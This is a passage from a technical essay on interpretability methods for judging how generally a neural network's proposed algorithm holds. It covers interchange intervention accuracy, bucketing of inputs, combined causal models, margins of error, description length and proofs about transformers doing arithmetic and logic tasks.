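| Tokenization | Each number is a single token | A number split into several tokens |
| Operators | +, −, × and ÷ | Square roots |
| Wording | A number, an operator, a number and "=" | "What is 226 plus 68?" |
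| Wrong answers | Only prompts that the model completes correctly | Any sum it gets wrong |

If "arithmetic with numbers up to 1,000" limits the results as well as the inputs, it includes about half of the possible additions but only 0.9% of the multiplications. There are 1,002,001 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. Of these, 501,501 have a sum in that range and 9,070 have a product in that range. More than a fifth of those products involve a zero.

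The same limit changes the mix of additions. Both numbers have three digits in 81% of all pairs of numbers below 1,000, but in only 64% of the pairs whose sum is at most 1,000. Under the limit, the hundreds column produces a carry only when the sum is exactly 1,000, so a network that could not carry out of that column would look almost perfect on this domain.

Tokenization affects what a test of longer numbers can establish. Llama3-8B represents 226 as a single token, so it would have to recover the digits before it could add by columns. A longer number may be split into several tokens. Barman and colleagues write that extra digits change the size of the input but not the rule. This is true of addition, but extra digits may also change how the number is split. A network that fails on four-digit numbers may lack a general rule, or it may have one and be unable to apply it to numbers split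 in a new way. Barman and colleagues cite research showing that success on longer numbers depends strongly on data formatting and on how a model represents positions.

Results for one arithmetic operator may not hold for another. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, so they treated the neuron-level circuit as four separate circuits, one per operator. A claim about how the model does "arithmetic" therefore covers three more circuits than a claim about how it adds.

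Nikankin and colleagues used prompts with no words and no worked examples. They left out the examples to keep components not directly linked to calculation out of the circuit. This makes the circuit easier to interpret, but leaves open whether the model uses the same mechanism for a sum in a word problem or a line of code.

### Leaving out the inputs a network gets wrong

Nikankin and colleagues kept only correctly completed prompts so that the circuit would contain only components responsible for correct answers. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) present a method for finding the inputs on which a proposed algorithm describes a network well. Their first step also keeps only inputs the network gets right, but their stated reason is to separate failures of the interpretation from the network's failures at the task.

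Suppose an investigator proposes that a network uses column addition, and the network outputs 703 for 457 + 346. Column addition gives 803, so the proposal mispredicts the output even before any intervention. If an interchange intervention on this input then gives an unexpected result, the investigator can't tell whether the alignment is wrong or the network has made its usual mistake. On inputs the network gets right, the proposal correctly predicts the output without an intervention, so a mismatch after one is evidence against the proposal or its alignment.

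The resulting score describes only the inputs that the network gets right. If the network is right on a share p of all inputs, and the explanation holds on a share c of those, then the network is both right and explained on p × c of all inputs. Suppose c is 95% for two networks, one right on 99% of inputs and the other on 40%. Both get the same score, but the first is right and explained on 94% of all inputs and the second on only 38%.

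The faithfulness score of Nikankin and colleagues has this property by construction. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the measure begins with the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit. Call this ratio NL. For the intact model M it is always 1 on correctly completed prompts, because the correct answer has the highest logit. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

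F(C) = (NL(C) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅)),

where ∅ means that every component has been replaced by its average. If NL(∅) were 0.50 and NL(C) were 0.98, faithfulness would be 0.48 / 0.50, or 0.96. Nikankin and colleagues report an average of 0.96 across the four operators. That figure compares the circuit with the model on prompts the model can do, so it would be the same if the model failed on most other prompts. To judge overall generality, a reader also needs the model's accuracy before any filtering.

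The filter's effect depends on that accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a network to 99.7% accuracy on a logic task, so they discarded almost nothing. When a network fails more often, the discarded inputs may be the most revealing ones. For example, the short-carry adder answers 703 for 457 + 346, and a few such errors would identify its procedure. If the filter removes them, the adder's remaining outputs are the same as those of school addition.

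Interchange interventions can sometimes recover the difference, because they put a network into states that neither input produces alone. The short-carry adder correctly computes both 457 + 341 = 798 and 128 + 214 = 342, so the filter keeps both sums. Suppose an investigator runs the adder on the first sum but copies in the carry from units to tens from the second. The tens column now adds up to 10. School addition would carry 1 to the hundreds and return 808, but the short-carry adder carries nothing to the hundreds and returns 708. An investigator who looked only at outputs, or tried only swaps that create no carry chain, would miss this difference.

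### Domains chosen after the fact

Filtering on correct answers is a mild form of choosing the task domain to fit the network. If a network gets at least one input right, an investigator can define the domain as the inputs it gets right and report an error of zero. For example, a program that always answers 5 adds perfectly on the six ordered pairs of whole numbers that sum to 5. If domains can be chosen this way, every rule that is ever right counts as fully general on some domain, and a scale of generality can't distinguish between them.

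Gerrymandering a task domain means changing the inputs while keeping the function fixed, the reverse of what Kripke's sceptic does. For example, a network that computes quus is a perfect quadder on all inputs, a perfect adder on numbers below 57, and a very poor adder on numbers up to 1,000. All three descriptions are true, so any objection to gerrymandering must be that some domains are illegitimate, and a defender of graded generality needs a way to say which.

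One option is to test a network against the function's full mathematical domain. Addition is defined for all whole numbers, so a network that adds correctly only below 57 is not a general adder. This standard prevents evaluators from choosing convenient inputs and applies equally to every network. But it is too strict to distinguish between networks, since every language model with an input limit fails it, as do pocket calculators and people. It also doesn't determine D, because infinitely many inputs cannot all have the same positive weight if the weights must add up to 1. Nor does it determine an input format, because addition is defined on numbers, while a network receives tokens. The usual compromise is to report accuracy at each length up to a maximum chosen by the evaluator.

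Using the distribution behind the training data as the domain avoids picking one with the result in mind. It also suits the PAC guarantee and measures how well a network has learned what it could from its training. But a finite set of examples doesn't determine that distribution. If every number in training was below 57, the domain might be the numbers below 57, or it might be all whole numbers, with large ones very rare. The training examples alone would be a poor domain, because a lookup table is perfect on them. Barman and colleagues cite experiments in which small transformers still worked on inputs slightly outside the training distribution but failed sharply on inputs further from it, so changing how close an input must be to count as from "the same distribution" can reverse the verdict.

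Expected use is the most relevant standard for deciding whether to deploy a network. A shop whose prices all end in 99 can rely on the short-carry adder, since the adder's failures on other numbers don't affect it. An investigator can list the expected inputs in advance and estimate their frequencies from records. Under this standard, two users may reach opposite verdicts on the same network, and a shop's verdict may no longer hold after it changes its prices. This is acceptable for judging reliability but less satisfactory for describing what the network has learned, because its internal process is the same in every shop.

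The remaining option allows investigators to find the boundary after looking at results, provided that they can describe it simply and that it holds on inputs they did not use to find it. A list of everything a network got right usually fails both conditions, because it may be nearly as long as the domain and can't be used to predict the result on a new input. An example that meets both is "The short-carry adder is right on three-digit numbers unless the tens digits add up to 9 and the units produce a carry", which one counterexample would refute.

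Li and colleagues test their boundaries in this way. In one experiment, a language model read ten short statements, such as one saying that John fills a cup with beer, and answered a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. This hypothesis described the model well mainly for the first three statements and the last one. On unseen inputs, a rule based on those four positions picked out a set with an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used the model's internal features reached 98%, but its boundary can't be described as briefly. A simpler boundary can therefore be less accurate, and the conditions don't specify how to weigh simplicity against accuracy.

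The simplicity of a description also depends on its vocabulary. "The tens digits add up to 9" is brief in decimal notation but clumsy in binary. "Both numbers are below 57" is brief in either, so a network that computes quus passes the test as an adder of small numbers. That verdict seems right, as long as the investigator reports the limit. The conditions prevent investigators from presenting a list of successes as a domain, but a domain that meets them can still be narrow.

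They also apply only within a set of inputs that someone has already picked. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, which "depends on a prior task construal", meaning that it needs a specified task and a candidate algorithm before it can look for a boundary. From the experiment with ten statements, they could discover that position matters less in the middle of the list, but not whether the same boundary would hold in a list of twenty or on the questions that the model had answered wrongly.

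## Measuring the share of inputs on which a proposed algorithm holds

An investigator can check a network's outputs one input at a time, but an interchange intervention requires two inputs. It copies an internal state from the network's run on a *source* input into its run on a *base* input. For the same base, the resulting output may match the proposed algorithm's prediction with one source but not with another. Any measure of how widely an algorithm describes a network's internal process must therefore apply to sets of inputs rather than single inputs.

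### Sets without a failed swap

Early studies looked for sets of inputs on which every swap of internal activations between inputs had the effect the proposed algorithm predicted. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested a BERT-based network that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They found subsets of their test sentences on which swaps had the effects predicted by an algorithm for handling negation, and concluded that the network at least partially contained the algorithm.

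In their 2021 paper on sentences such as "every baker eats no bread", Geiger and colleagues measured how large such subsets were. They took 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly and ran all one million ordered swaps among them, for each variable of the algorithm and each location they considered. They treated the examples as points in a graph and joined two points if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted output. A *clique* is a set of points that are all joined to one another, so the algorithm has no exceptions within it. The largest cliques contained a significant number of the examples for almost every variable, but were much smaller in the weaker network. Geiger and colleagues claimed to have explained the network only on the examples inside a clique.

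They also required each clique to include at least one *impactful* swap, meaning one that, according to the algorithm, should change the output. Without this condition, a clique could contain only swaps that should change nothing, and a location that the network does not use would pass the test. The requirement is still weak, since a single impactful swap per clique satisfies it.

When a few swaps fail at random, the search for cliques has the opposite fault and gives the algorithm too little credit. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call the early practice "too rigid" because a single failed swap disqualifies a set. Suppose that 99% of the pairs among 1,000 inputs pass in both directions and the failures are random. A set of 400 inputs contains 79,800 pairs, so the chance that none of them fails is about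 1 in 10³⁴⁸. There are only about 10²⁹⁰ such sets, so the algorithm would almost certainly get credit for fewer than 400 inputs, even though it is right about 99% of the pairs.

### Why one average misleads

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) avoids this problem by averaging over swaps. Let agree(b, s) be 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output when each runs on base b with the state from source s, and 0 otherwise. For m swaps,

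IIA = (1/m) × Σ agree(b, s).

To use the formula, the investigator must choose which pairs to test and what counts as the same output. *PLOT* (2026) treats the second choice as depending on the task. For addition, two answers could count as the same if they differ by at most δ.

A perfect score also doesn't show that the algorithm matches the network on every possible internal state. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that interchange interventions test only states that the network produces on actual inputs. An algorithm could score 100% on numbers from 1 to 10 and still fail on states that only larger numbers would produce.

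Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, because very different patterns of failure can have the same average. For example, a network might add three numbers from 1 to 10, X + Y + Z, by computing X + Y, storing the result at one location, and then adding Z. It stores X + Y when X is 7 or less. When X is 8 or more, it stores the negative of X + Y, and a later step uses X to reverse the sign. The network computes X + Y first and gives the right total on every input.

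Swaps between two inputs with small X succeed, and so do swaps between two inputs with large X. But if the base is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source is 9 + 2 + 7, the location receives −11 instead of 11, and the network returns −3 instead of 19. Swaps in the other direction fail for the same reason. Let p be the share of inputs with small X. Both inputs have small X with probability p², and both have large X with probability (1 − p)², so

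IIA = p² + (1 − p)².

Here p is 0.7, so the score is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, or 58%. The network follows the algorithm on every input, but this score suggests that it does so only a little more than half the time. An alignment that also copied the signal for reversing the sign would score 100%.

The same 58% can arise in other ways. The table compares three patterns of failure among 1,000 inputs.

| Pattern of successful swaps | IIA | Largest set without a failed swap |
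|---|---|---|
| All swaps within a group of 700 and within a group of 300, none between the groups | 58% | 700 |
| All swaps within one group of 762, no others | 58% | 762 |
| Each swap succeeds with a 58% chance, independently of the rest | 58% | About 10 |

In the second pattern, the algorithm fails completely on the 238 inputs outside the group, while in the third it works on no sizeable group. An investigator who knows only the average cannot distinguish these cases, and so cannot say what share of inputs the algorithm holds on.

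### Combining several algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues looked for groups of inputs on which different algorithms hold. They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, until it correctly added any three numbers from 1 to 10. This gave them 1,000 inputs, with no wrong answers to filter out.

They then tested seven hypotheses about what each of the network's 12 layers had computed. In three, part of a layer held one of the numbers before any addition. In another three, it held the sum of two numbers, and in the last it held the total. Up to layer 4, they could locate each separate number, and at layer 11 only the total. In between, every hypothesis except the one about the total was only partly accurate. Among the sums of two numbers, X + Y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

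The hypothesis about the total scored 100% at every layer because a large enough part of any layer contains everything the answer depends on. Swapping that part replaces the base's answer with the source's. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the *trivial model*, since it is always right and reveals nothing about intermediate steps.

A *combined model* divides the inputs among several hypotheses. In their illustration, a network adds X + Y first when X is 3 or less, adds Y + Z first when X is 4, 5 or 6, and computes the total in one step when X is larger. The last group belongs to the trivial model. The *strength* of a combined model is the share of inputs that it doesn't assign to the trivial model:

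strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

In the illustration, strength is 60%. Faithfulness, which here means IIA, trades off against strength. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives 100% faithfulness but 0% strength. Assigning every input to X + Y raises strength to 100% but lowers faithfulness to that hypothesis's score on the entire domain.

To find a good division, Pîslar and colleagues first build an *evaluation graph* for each hypothesis. The points are inputs, and the line between two points has a weight of 1 if the swaps in both directions succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The average weight over all pairs in a set is the set's IIA. They then choose a faithfulness threshold, λ, and assign inputs greedily, taking the best available option at each step:

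1. For each hypothesis, sort the unassigned inputs by how well they connect to the others.
2. Go through the sorted inputs and add each one to a set if the set's IIA stays at or above λ.
3. Give the largest of the resulting sets to its hypothesis, and remove those inputs.
4. Repeat until no hypothesis can take any more inputs, and assign the rest to the trivial model.

An example with eight inputs and a λ of 0.4 illustrates the method. One hypothesis has an IIA of 8/28, or about 0.29, on all eight inputs but 0.45 on five of them, so the combined model uses it for those five. The other hypothesis has no successful swaps among the remaining three, so the combined model uses the trivial model for them. The combined model therefore has a strength of 5/8, or about 62%.

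On the addition task, the method was applied to layer 7 with thresholds of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. At the higher thresholds, combining the hypothesis that the layer represents a separate number, such as X, with the hypothesis that it represents a partial sum, such as X + Y, explained more inputs than either hypothesis alone. Combining all the hypotheses gave the strongest result. These findings are consistent with the layer having added two of the numbers on some inputs but not yet on others.

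The other task used Boolean logic, where every value is true or false. Each prompt combined two values with "and" or "or", with an optional "not" before each value and before the whole expression, giving 64 possible inputs. GPT-2 small again learned to answer all of them. At layer 10 and 100% faithfulness, no single hypothesis explained more than 50% of the inputs (32 of 64). One combination of hypotheses explained 75% (48 inputs). Another, which paired the "not" before the first value with a variable from a different way of solving the expression, explained 88% (56 inputs).

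Some increase in coverage is expected, because the method starts with the hypothesis that covers the most inputs and then adds others, so the combination covers at least as many inputs as its best member. The evidence is therefore the size of the increase, and an increase from 32 inputs to 56 is substantial. But the combined model also has a longer description, because it needs two hypotheses and a list of the inputs that belong to each. With enough hypotheses, the method could use a separate one for every input, which would make the model a lookup table.

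The measured share also depends on λ. At 80% faithfulness, every hypothesis on the logic task, combined or not, covered all 64 inputs. The task has only two possible outputs, so a wrong hypothesis can often predict the right one by chance. An 80% threshold is therefore much less demanding for Boolean logic than for sums with 28 possible totals.

### Weighting by the input distribution

Strength counts every input equally, but the general definition of coverage weights inputs by the distribution D. Let T be the set of inputs assigned to the trivial model. The weighted version is

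strength_D = 1 − Σ D(x), where the sum runs over the inputs in T.

A hypothesis's strength is the share of inputs, weighted by D, on which its non-trivial explanation holds at faithfulness λ. Suppose a hypothesis explains all sums in which X is 7 or less. Its strength is 70% if all inputs are equally likely, but only 10% if nine in ten of a user's sums have an X of 8 or more.

The average over swaps needs weights as well. If the investigator draws base and source independently from D, then

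IIA_D = Σ D(b) × D(s) × agree(b, s), summed over all ordered pairs.

In the example with reversed signs, p is the weight of the inputs with small X. Changing the input distribution to give them 95% of the weight raises the IIA from 58% to 90.5%, and giving them half lowers it to 50%. The network and the alignment are the same in all three cases.

Changing the input distribution can raise the share of failed swaps more than the share of wrong outputs. If the new distribution gives each input at most c times its old weight, it can give a pair of inputs up to c² times its old weight. The share of failed swaps can therefore grow by a factor of up to c², while the share of wrong outputs can grow by a factor of at most c. For example, suppose 5% of swaps fail, and all the failures are between members of one half of the inputs. Restricting the distribution to that half doubles the weight of each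 input in it, so c is 2. Pairs within that half made up 25% of all pairs, so the failure rate rises to 5/25, or 20%, four times the original rate.

Reweighting cannot create failures in a set that has none, so at 100% faithfulness a change of distribution affects only strength. At lower thresholds, the investigator also has to check that each group still reaches λ under the new weights. The greedy search should also compare groups by total weight instead of size, because otherwise it picks a large group of rare inputs over a small group of common ones.

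### Bucketing the inputs

Li and colleagues' method for finding the boundary of an explanation also begins with a graph, the *interchangeability graph*, which joins two inputs only if the swaps succeed in both directions for every variable in the hypothesis. The *density* of a set of inputs is the share of its pairs that are joined. Li and colleagues look for a *quasi-clique*, a set whose density is at least γ, which they set at 0.98 throughout. They call this set the target bucket. They don't require a perfect clique, in which every pair is joined, because a few random failures would then break up a large group.

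Density is stricter than IIA because when only one of a pair's two swaps succeeds, that success counts toward IIA but not density. If the density is d, successful swaps in joined pairs make up a share d of all swaps, and each remaining pair has at most one success out of two. IIA therefore lies between d and (1 + d)/2, so a bucket with a density of 0.98 has an IIA of at least 98%.

The last step is to train a classifier that predicts whether a new input belongs in the bucket. It can use labels that people understand, such as a statement's position in a list, or features of the network's internal state. Li and colleagues get the internal features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. If swaps succeed on the new inputs the classifier picks out, the boundary holds beyond the original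 sample.

#### A logic task

For their first experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C each compare two of six symbols in the prompt and are true half the time. They searched the network for the final answer and found a location in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. Bucketing divided the inputs into those where "A and B" is false and those where it is true. IIA was high for pairs of inputs from the same bucket and low for pairs from different buckets.

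A location that holds only C would produce almost this result. After a swap, the network would combine "A and B" from the base with C from the source, whereas the hypothesis predicts the source's full answer. The two differ only when C is false in the source and "A and B" has different values in the two inputs, which has a probability of 1/2 × 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 18.75%, so the IIA would be 81.25%. The simpler formula p² + (1 − p)² gives only 62.5% for buckets of this size because it assumes that all swaps between buckets fail, when half of them succeed by chance because the answers are true or false.

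High IIA within a bucket isn't always informative either. When "A and B" is true, the answer is true whatever C is, so every swap within that bucket should leave the answer unchanged, and would do so even if the location had no connection to the task. Only the other bucket, with about three quarters of the inputs, tests the hypothesis. Counting the impactful swaps of Geiger and colleagues would show this difference between the buckets, because the one where "A and B" is true contains none. If only impactful swaps counted across the whole domain, the location that holds C would score 70% instead of 81.25%.

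Li and colleagues treated the split as a sign that their hypothesis lacked a variable. They added "A and B" and found a later position, in layer 7, that matched it almost perfectly. An earlier position, in layer 5, matched it only partly, and bucketing the inputs there separated them by the value of A. Starting from the final answer alone, they had recovered how the network computes "A and B" from A and B, then uses it to compute the answer. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" and not "(A or C) and (B or C)". These expressions have the same value on every input, so testing outputs could not have distinguished them.

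#### Finding an entity in a list

The experiment with ten statements about people filling containers used the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which answered more than 98% of the questions correctly. To test the hypothesis about position, Li and colleagues drew 512 correctly answered prompts and swapped the model's layer 15 state at the end of the question. The graph had a density of 24%, so the overall interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was between 24% and 62%.

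On new inputs, the rule that accepts only the first three positions and the last one had a density of 81% and an IIA of 90%. The classifier based on internal features had a density of 97% and an IIA of 98%. These scores are stronger evidence than those from the logic task because a location without influence could not reach 90%. If the four positions are equally common, three quarters of the swaps within the bucket involve two different positions and should make the model retrieve a different statement.

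The rule covers about 40% of inputs if questions are spread evenly over the ten positions. This figure is as important as the IIA, because a classifier can raise its IIA by accepting fewer inputs. Earlier researchers had found by hand that the hypothesis fails in the middle of the list, so this case is a useful check that the method can find a real boundary.

#### The language of a city

The third experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and prompts about the language spoken in a given city. A network's state for "Paris" also carries its country, continent and time zone. Li and colleagues searched layer 14 for a part of the state that would change the language when swapped but leave the other attributes alone. On held-out data, the best alignment had an IIA of only 14.3%. Bucketing revealed a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The IIA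 for the remaining cities was very low.

This is not evidence that the hypothesis holds for English and Spanish. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so no swap within that bucket is impactful, and a location that had nothing to do with language would also score close to 100% there. Over all cities, such a location's score would be the probability that two randomly chosen cities share a language, which is about 13% if 30% of the cities are English-speaking, 20% are Spanish-speaking and the rest each have a different language.

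Li and colleagues also interpret the result as a failure, concluding that the alignment kept a rough division into a few languages but lost the detail needed for swaps between them. A classifier using internal features reproduced the buckets with 90% accuracy, so the division corresponds to something in the network. But the division marks where swaps are harmless, and an investigator who reported only the 98% would greatly overstate the algorithm's coverage.

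### Sampling error

All these scores are estimates when the domain is too large to test every pair. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives margins of error for them. It treats a score as an average over two distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions, both of which the investigator must declare in advance.

The measured share can depend heavily on the distribution of interventions. Asiaee trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and compared it with simplified versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test copied the values of randomly chosen kept units from one image's run to another's, in both the original and the simplified network. When each unit had a 10% chance of being copied, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. The inputs and the explanation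 were the same in both tests, so a report of coverage should describe the interventions as well as D.

For n independent swaps, fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin. With probability at least 1 − η, the estimate is within

√( ln(2/η) / (2n) )

of the true value. At 95% confidence, η is 0.05, and 1,000 swaps give a margin of 4.3 percentage points. A margin of 1 point takes about 18,400 swaps.

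Investigators often check their results as they go and stop when the score looks good, which makes this margin too narrow. Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, which are margins that hold at every sample size at once, so an investigator can stop at any time. These margins are wider, at 4.6 points instead of 1.9 after 5,000 swaps.

A version based on betting recovers much of the lost precision. For each possible value of the true score, it simulates a gambler who bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the gambler is unlikely ever to multiply the starting money by 20, so an investigator can reject the value if that happens. The method needs fewer swaps when the results vary little. It needed 64 tests to certify that the best simplified digit network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time, compared with 1,141 using the wider margins.

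Investigators may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this and corrects the average by giving less weight to swaps the investigator chose more often than the declared distribution specifies. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased, but targeted sampling didn't save time in his comparisons. In one borderline case, certifying 90% agreement took a median of 3,800 tests when the sampling followed earlier failures and 1,217 with ordinary sampling.

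These margins assume that each test uses a fresh pair of inputs, but an interchangeability graph uses the same inputs in many pairs. The 512 prompts in the experiment with ten statements form 130,816 pairs, and each prompt appears in 511 of them. Treating all the pairs as independent would give a margin of 0.4 points. Dividing the prompts into 256 pairs that share no prompt gives a margin of 8.5 points, which is a safer guide to how well the graph represents other prompts.

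Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score from showing that the score measures the right thing. His method can certify that 98% of swaps between English-speaking cities succeed, but not that those swaps show how the network represents language. The method also takes the alignment as given. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) warns that the choice of alignment can weaken what a successful test certifies, and a narrow margin of error does not prevent this.

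### What the searches can miss or overstate

Bucketing selects inputs because swaps succeeded on them, so one could object that the investigator chose the domain to fit the algorithm. Even if each swap independently has only a 58% chance of success, a search through 1,000 inputs can find about 10 with no failures among them. Chance successes like these can't explain a bucket of several hundred, but they can add inputs to a real bucket, so the IIA measured during the search will tend to be too high.

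Asiaee's simplest correction for choosing the best of K candidates is to divide the allowed error probability, η, by K. This works for a few dozen layers or circuits but is impractical for subsets of inputs, because 1,000 inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets. Testing on new inputs is more practical, and Li and colleagues test their classifiers this way.

Pîslar and colleagues could not test on new inputs because their graphs already contained the entire domain. Using the entire domain removes sampling error but not the risk of overfitting the alignment. On the logic task, they searched for 256-dimensional parts of an 11,520-dimensional state. They trained each alignment on 4,096 swaps, which is also the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can form. The reported coverage of 75% or 88% may therefore include swaps on which the alignment was trained. Training the alignment on some inputs and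 building the graph from others would show how much this matters.

Greedy search can underestimate coverage. Suppose one input is compatible with 20 others, none of which are compatible with each other, while a separate group of 10 inputs are all compatible with one another. A search for a perfect clique that starts from the best-connected input finds only a pair and misses the group of 10. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeping the largest result. Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, so neither team can guarantee that it has found the largest set. Any set the search finds still meets its threshold on the tested inputs, so its size is a lower bound on the size of the largest possible bucket.

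A larger limitation is that nearly all of these experiments test one intermediate variable at a time, so they don't establish that a whole algorithm holds. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that errors may accumulate when a hypothesis has several interacting variables. Column addition of three-digit numbers has at least five such variables (three column totals and two carries). If swaps of each variable succeed 98% of the time and the failures are independent, all five succeed together 90% of the time. For twenty-digit numbers, which have 39 such variables, all of them succeed together 45% of the time.

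## The number of rules a network needs and how it grows with the domain

Suppose two networks add two-digit numbers correctly on every input, counting 07 as a two-digit number. One stores all 10,000 sums in a table, and the other runs column addition. Each has an explanation with 100% coverage, since "it looks up the stored sum" describes the first network as completely as "it adds by columns" describes the second. Coverage alone therefore can't show that one runs a general algorithm while the other holds 10,000 rules that each cover one input. The explanations differ in how much they have to contain and in how quickly that amount grows with the domain.

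### Tables, partial rules and column addition

A full table for adding two n-digit numbers needs 10²ⁿ entries, because each number can take 10ⁿ values. Column addition needs only 200 entries (10 × 10 × 2), because the result in each column depends on just the two digits and whether a carry comes in. These entries, plus an instruction to repeat the step in the next column, work for every n.

For one-digit numbers, the full table is shorter, with 100 entries against 200 for column addition. Comparing them at a single domain size can therefore be misleading, and comparing how they grow is more informative. Each extra digit multiplies the size of the full table by 100 but adds no entries for column addition.

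Partial rules fall between these extremes. A network could store the adder that works out each carry from only the k columns to its right as a flat list, with one rule for every combination of digits in a column and those k columns. The list has 100ᵏ⁺¹ rules and works for every column. But longer numbers have more places where a long carry chain can occur, so k has to rise to keep the error low. The table gives the shortest such list with an error of at most 1% when all digits are equally likely.

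| Digits | Full table | Look-back list, error up to 1% | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | 200 |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 200 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 200 |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁸ | 200 |
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 200 |

The adder's mistakes, which need a carry followed by k columns that each add up to 9, have a probability of 0.45 × 10⁻ᵏ at any one place, and a long sum has roughly n places. Setting 0.45 × n × 10⁻ᵏ equal to the allowed error ε and solving for the length of the list gives about

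20 × n² / ε² rules.

Doubling the number of digits therefore makes the list about four times as long, and so does halving the allowed error, though the actual length rises in jumps because k is a whole number. If no error is allowed, k has to reach the units column, and the list becomes as long as the full table. For twenty-digit numbers, accepting an error of 1% shortens the list from 10⁴⁰ rules to 10⁸.

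### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence. He imagined a machine built for the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation of limited length and tries to tell whether the other party is a person. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits within the time limit in an enormous table. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line. It would do as well in the test as a person, but Block held that the only intelligence it showed was its programmers'.

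Nobody could build Block's table. If the judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn, a ten-turn conversation would need 10³⁰ stored replies, and an eleventh turn would need a thousand times as many. Block's argument requires only that the table be possible in principle, but its growth is what matters for a scale of generality. The time limit on the conversation makes the domain finite, so a table can cover it, but every extension of the limit requires a far larger table.

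Beckmann and Queloz mention Block's machine in connection with the view that language models memorize on a huge scale. Counting the entries a table would need can sometimes settle whether a network is a pure table, without inspecting its internals. A model with billions of weights cannot store 10⁴⁰ sums, so high accuracy at adding random twenty-digit numbers would rule out a table, though not a list of partial rules.

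### Measuring the length of a description

The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, also weighs rules against errors. It favours the explanation of a set of data that minimizes

(length of the rule) + (length of the data, given the rule).

The second part is close to zero if the rule predicts everything correctly, and otherwise it has to correct the rule's mistakes. An error tolerance allows some of these corrections to be left out.

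How much this saves depends on whether the errors have a pattern. The short-carry adder is wrong on 45,000 three-digit pairs, exactly those where the tens digits add up to 9 and the units produce a carry. Tolerating these errors saves only the one sentence needed to describe them. A table with 45,000 wrong entries at random places has the same error rate, but tolerating its errors saves far more, because just listing which entries are wrong takes about 265,000 bits.

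Description length also changes during training. Beckmann and Queloz report that when a network groks, its estimated complexity rises while it memorizes examples and falls just as it begins to generalize. The complexity has to be estimated because no general method can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object.

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Column addition takes one word in a language with a built-in word for addition, and so would any particular table if the language had a word for it. However, a standard result is that the shortest descriptions of the same thing in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount may be large enough to reverse a comparison between two mechanisms on a small domain, but it does not grow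 with n, so it can't turn a description that grows like 10²ⁿ into one that stays constant.

The reply holds only if both languages are general-purpose. In a language that can't express repetition, column addition needs a separate copy of its 200 cases for each column, or 200n in all. This matters for transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and can't repeat a step indefinitely while producing one token. A transformer's shortest mechanism for exact addition may well grow with n, though 4,000 cases for twenty-digit numbers is still far fewer than 10⁴⁰.

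A single network accepts inputs only up to some size, so investigators cannot observe how its description grows as inputs become arbitrarily large. They could start with a small part of the domain, count the components the network needs to keep its error there below ε, and repeat the count as they widen the domain. The count would rise with every new input if the network worked as a lookup table, but would level off or rise by a fixed amount per digit if it added column by column.

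A harder problem is that even the full table has a short description. A programmer could generate all of it from the sentence "for each pair of numbers, store their sum." But confirming that this sentence is true of a particular network takes a long time, because the entries are independent and any of them could be wrong, so someone has to check them all. To confirm that a network adds by columns, an investigator has to check only 200 cases and that the same cases apply in each column. A useful measure of length should therefore include the work of checking the description against the network.

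### Proofs of a network's accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this work in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. For each network, they proved statements of the form "this network is right on at least a fraction b of all possible inputs".

The first part of a proof is a calculation that takes the network's weights and returns b. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any network with this design, b can't exceed the true accuracy. The argument is short and the same for every network, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

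Two proofs about the network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. A brute-force calculation runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and returns the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. A calculation that always returns 0 is very short, but it guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0, which is *vacuous* because it is true of any network. Any better proof has to use knowledge of how the network works.

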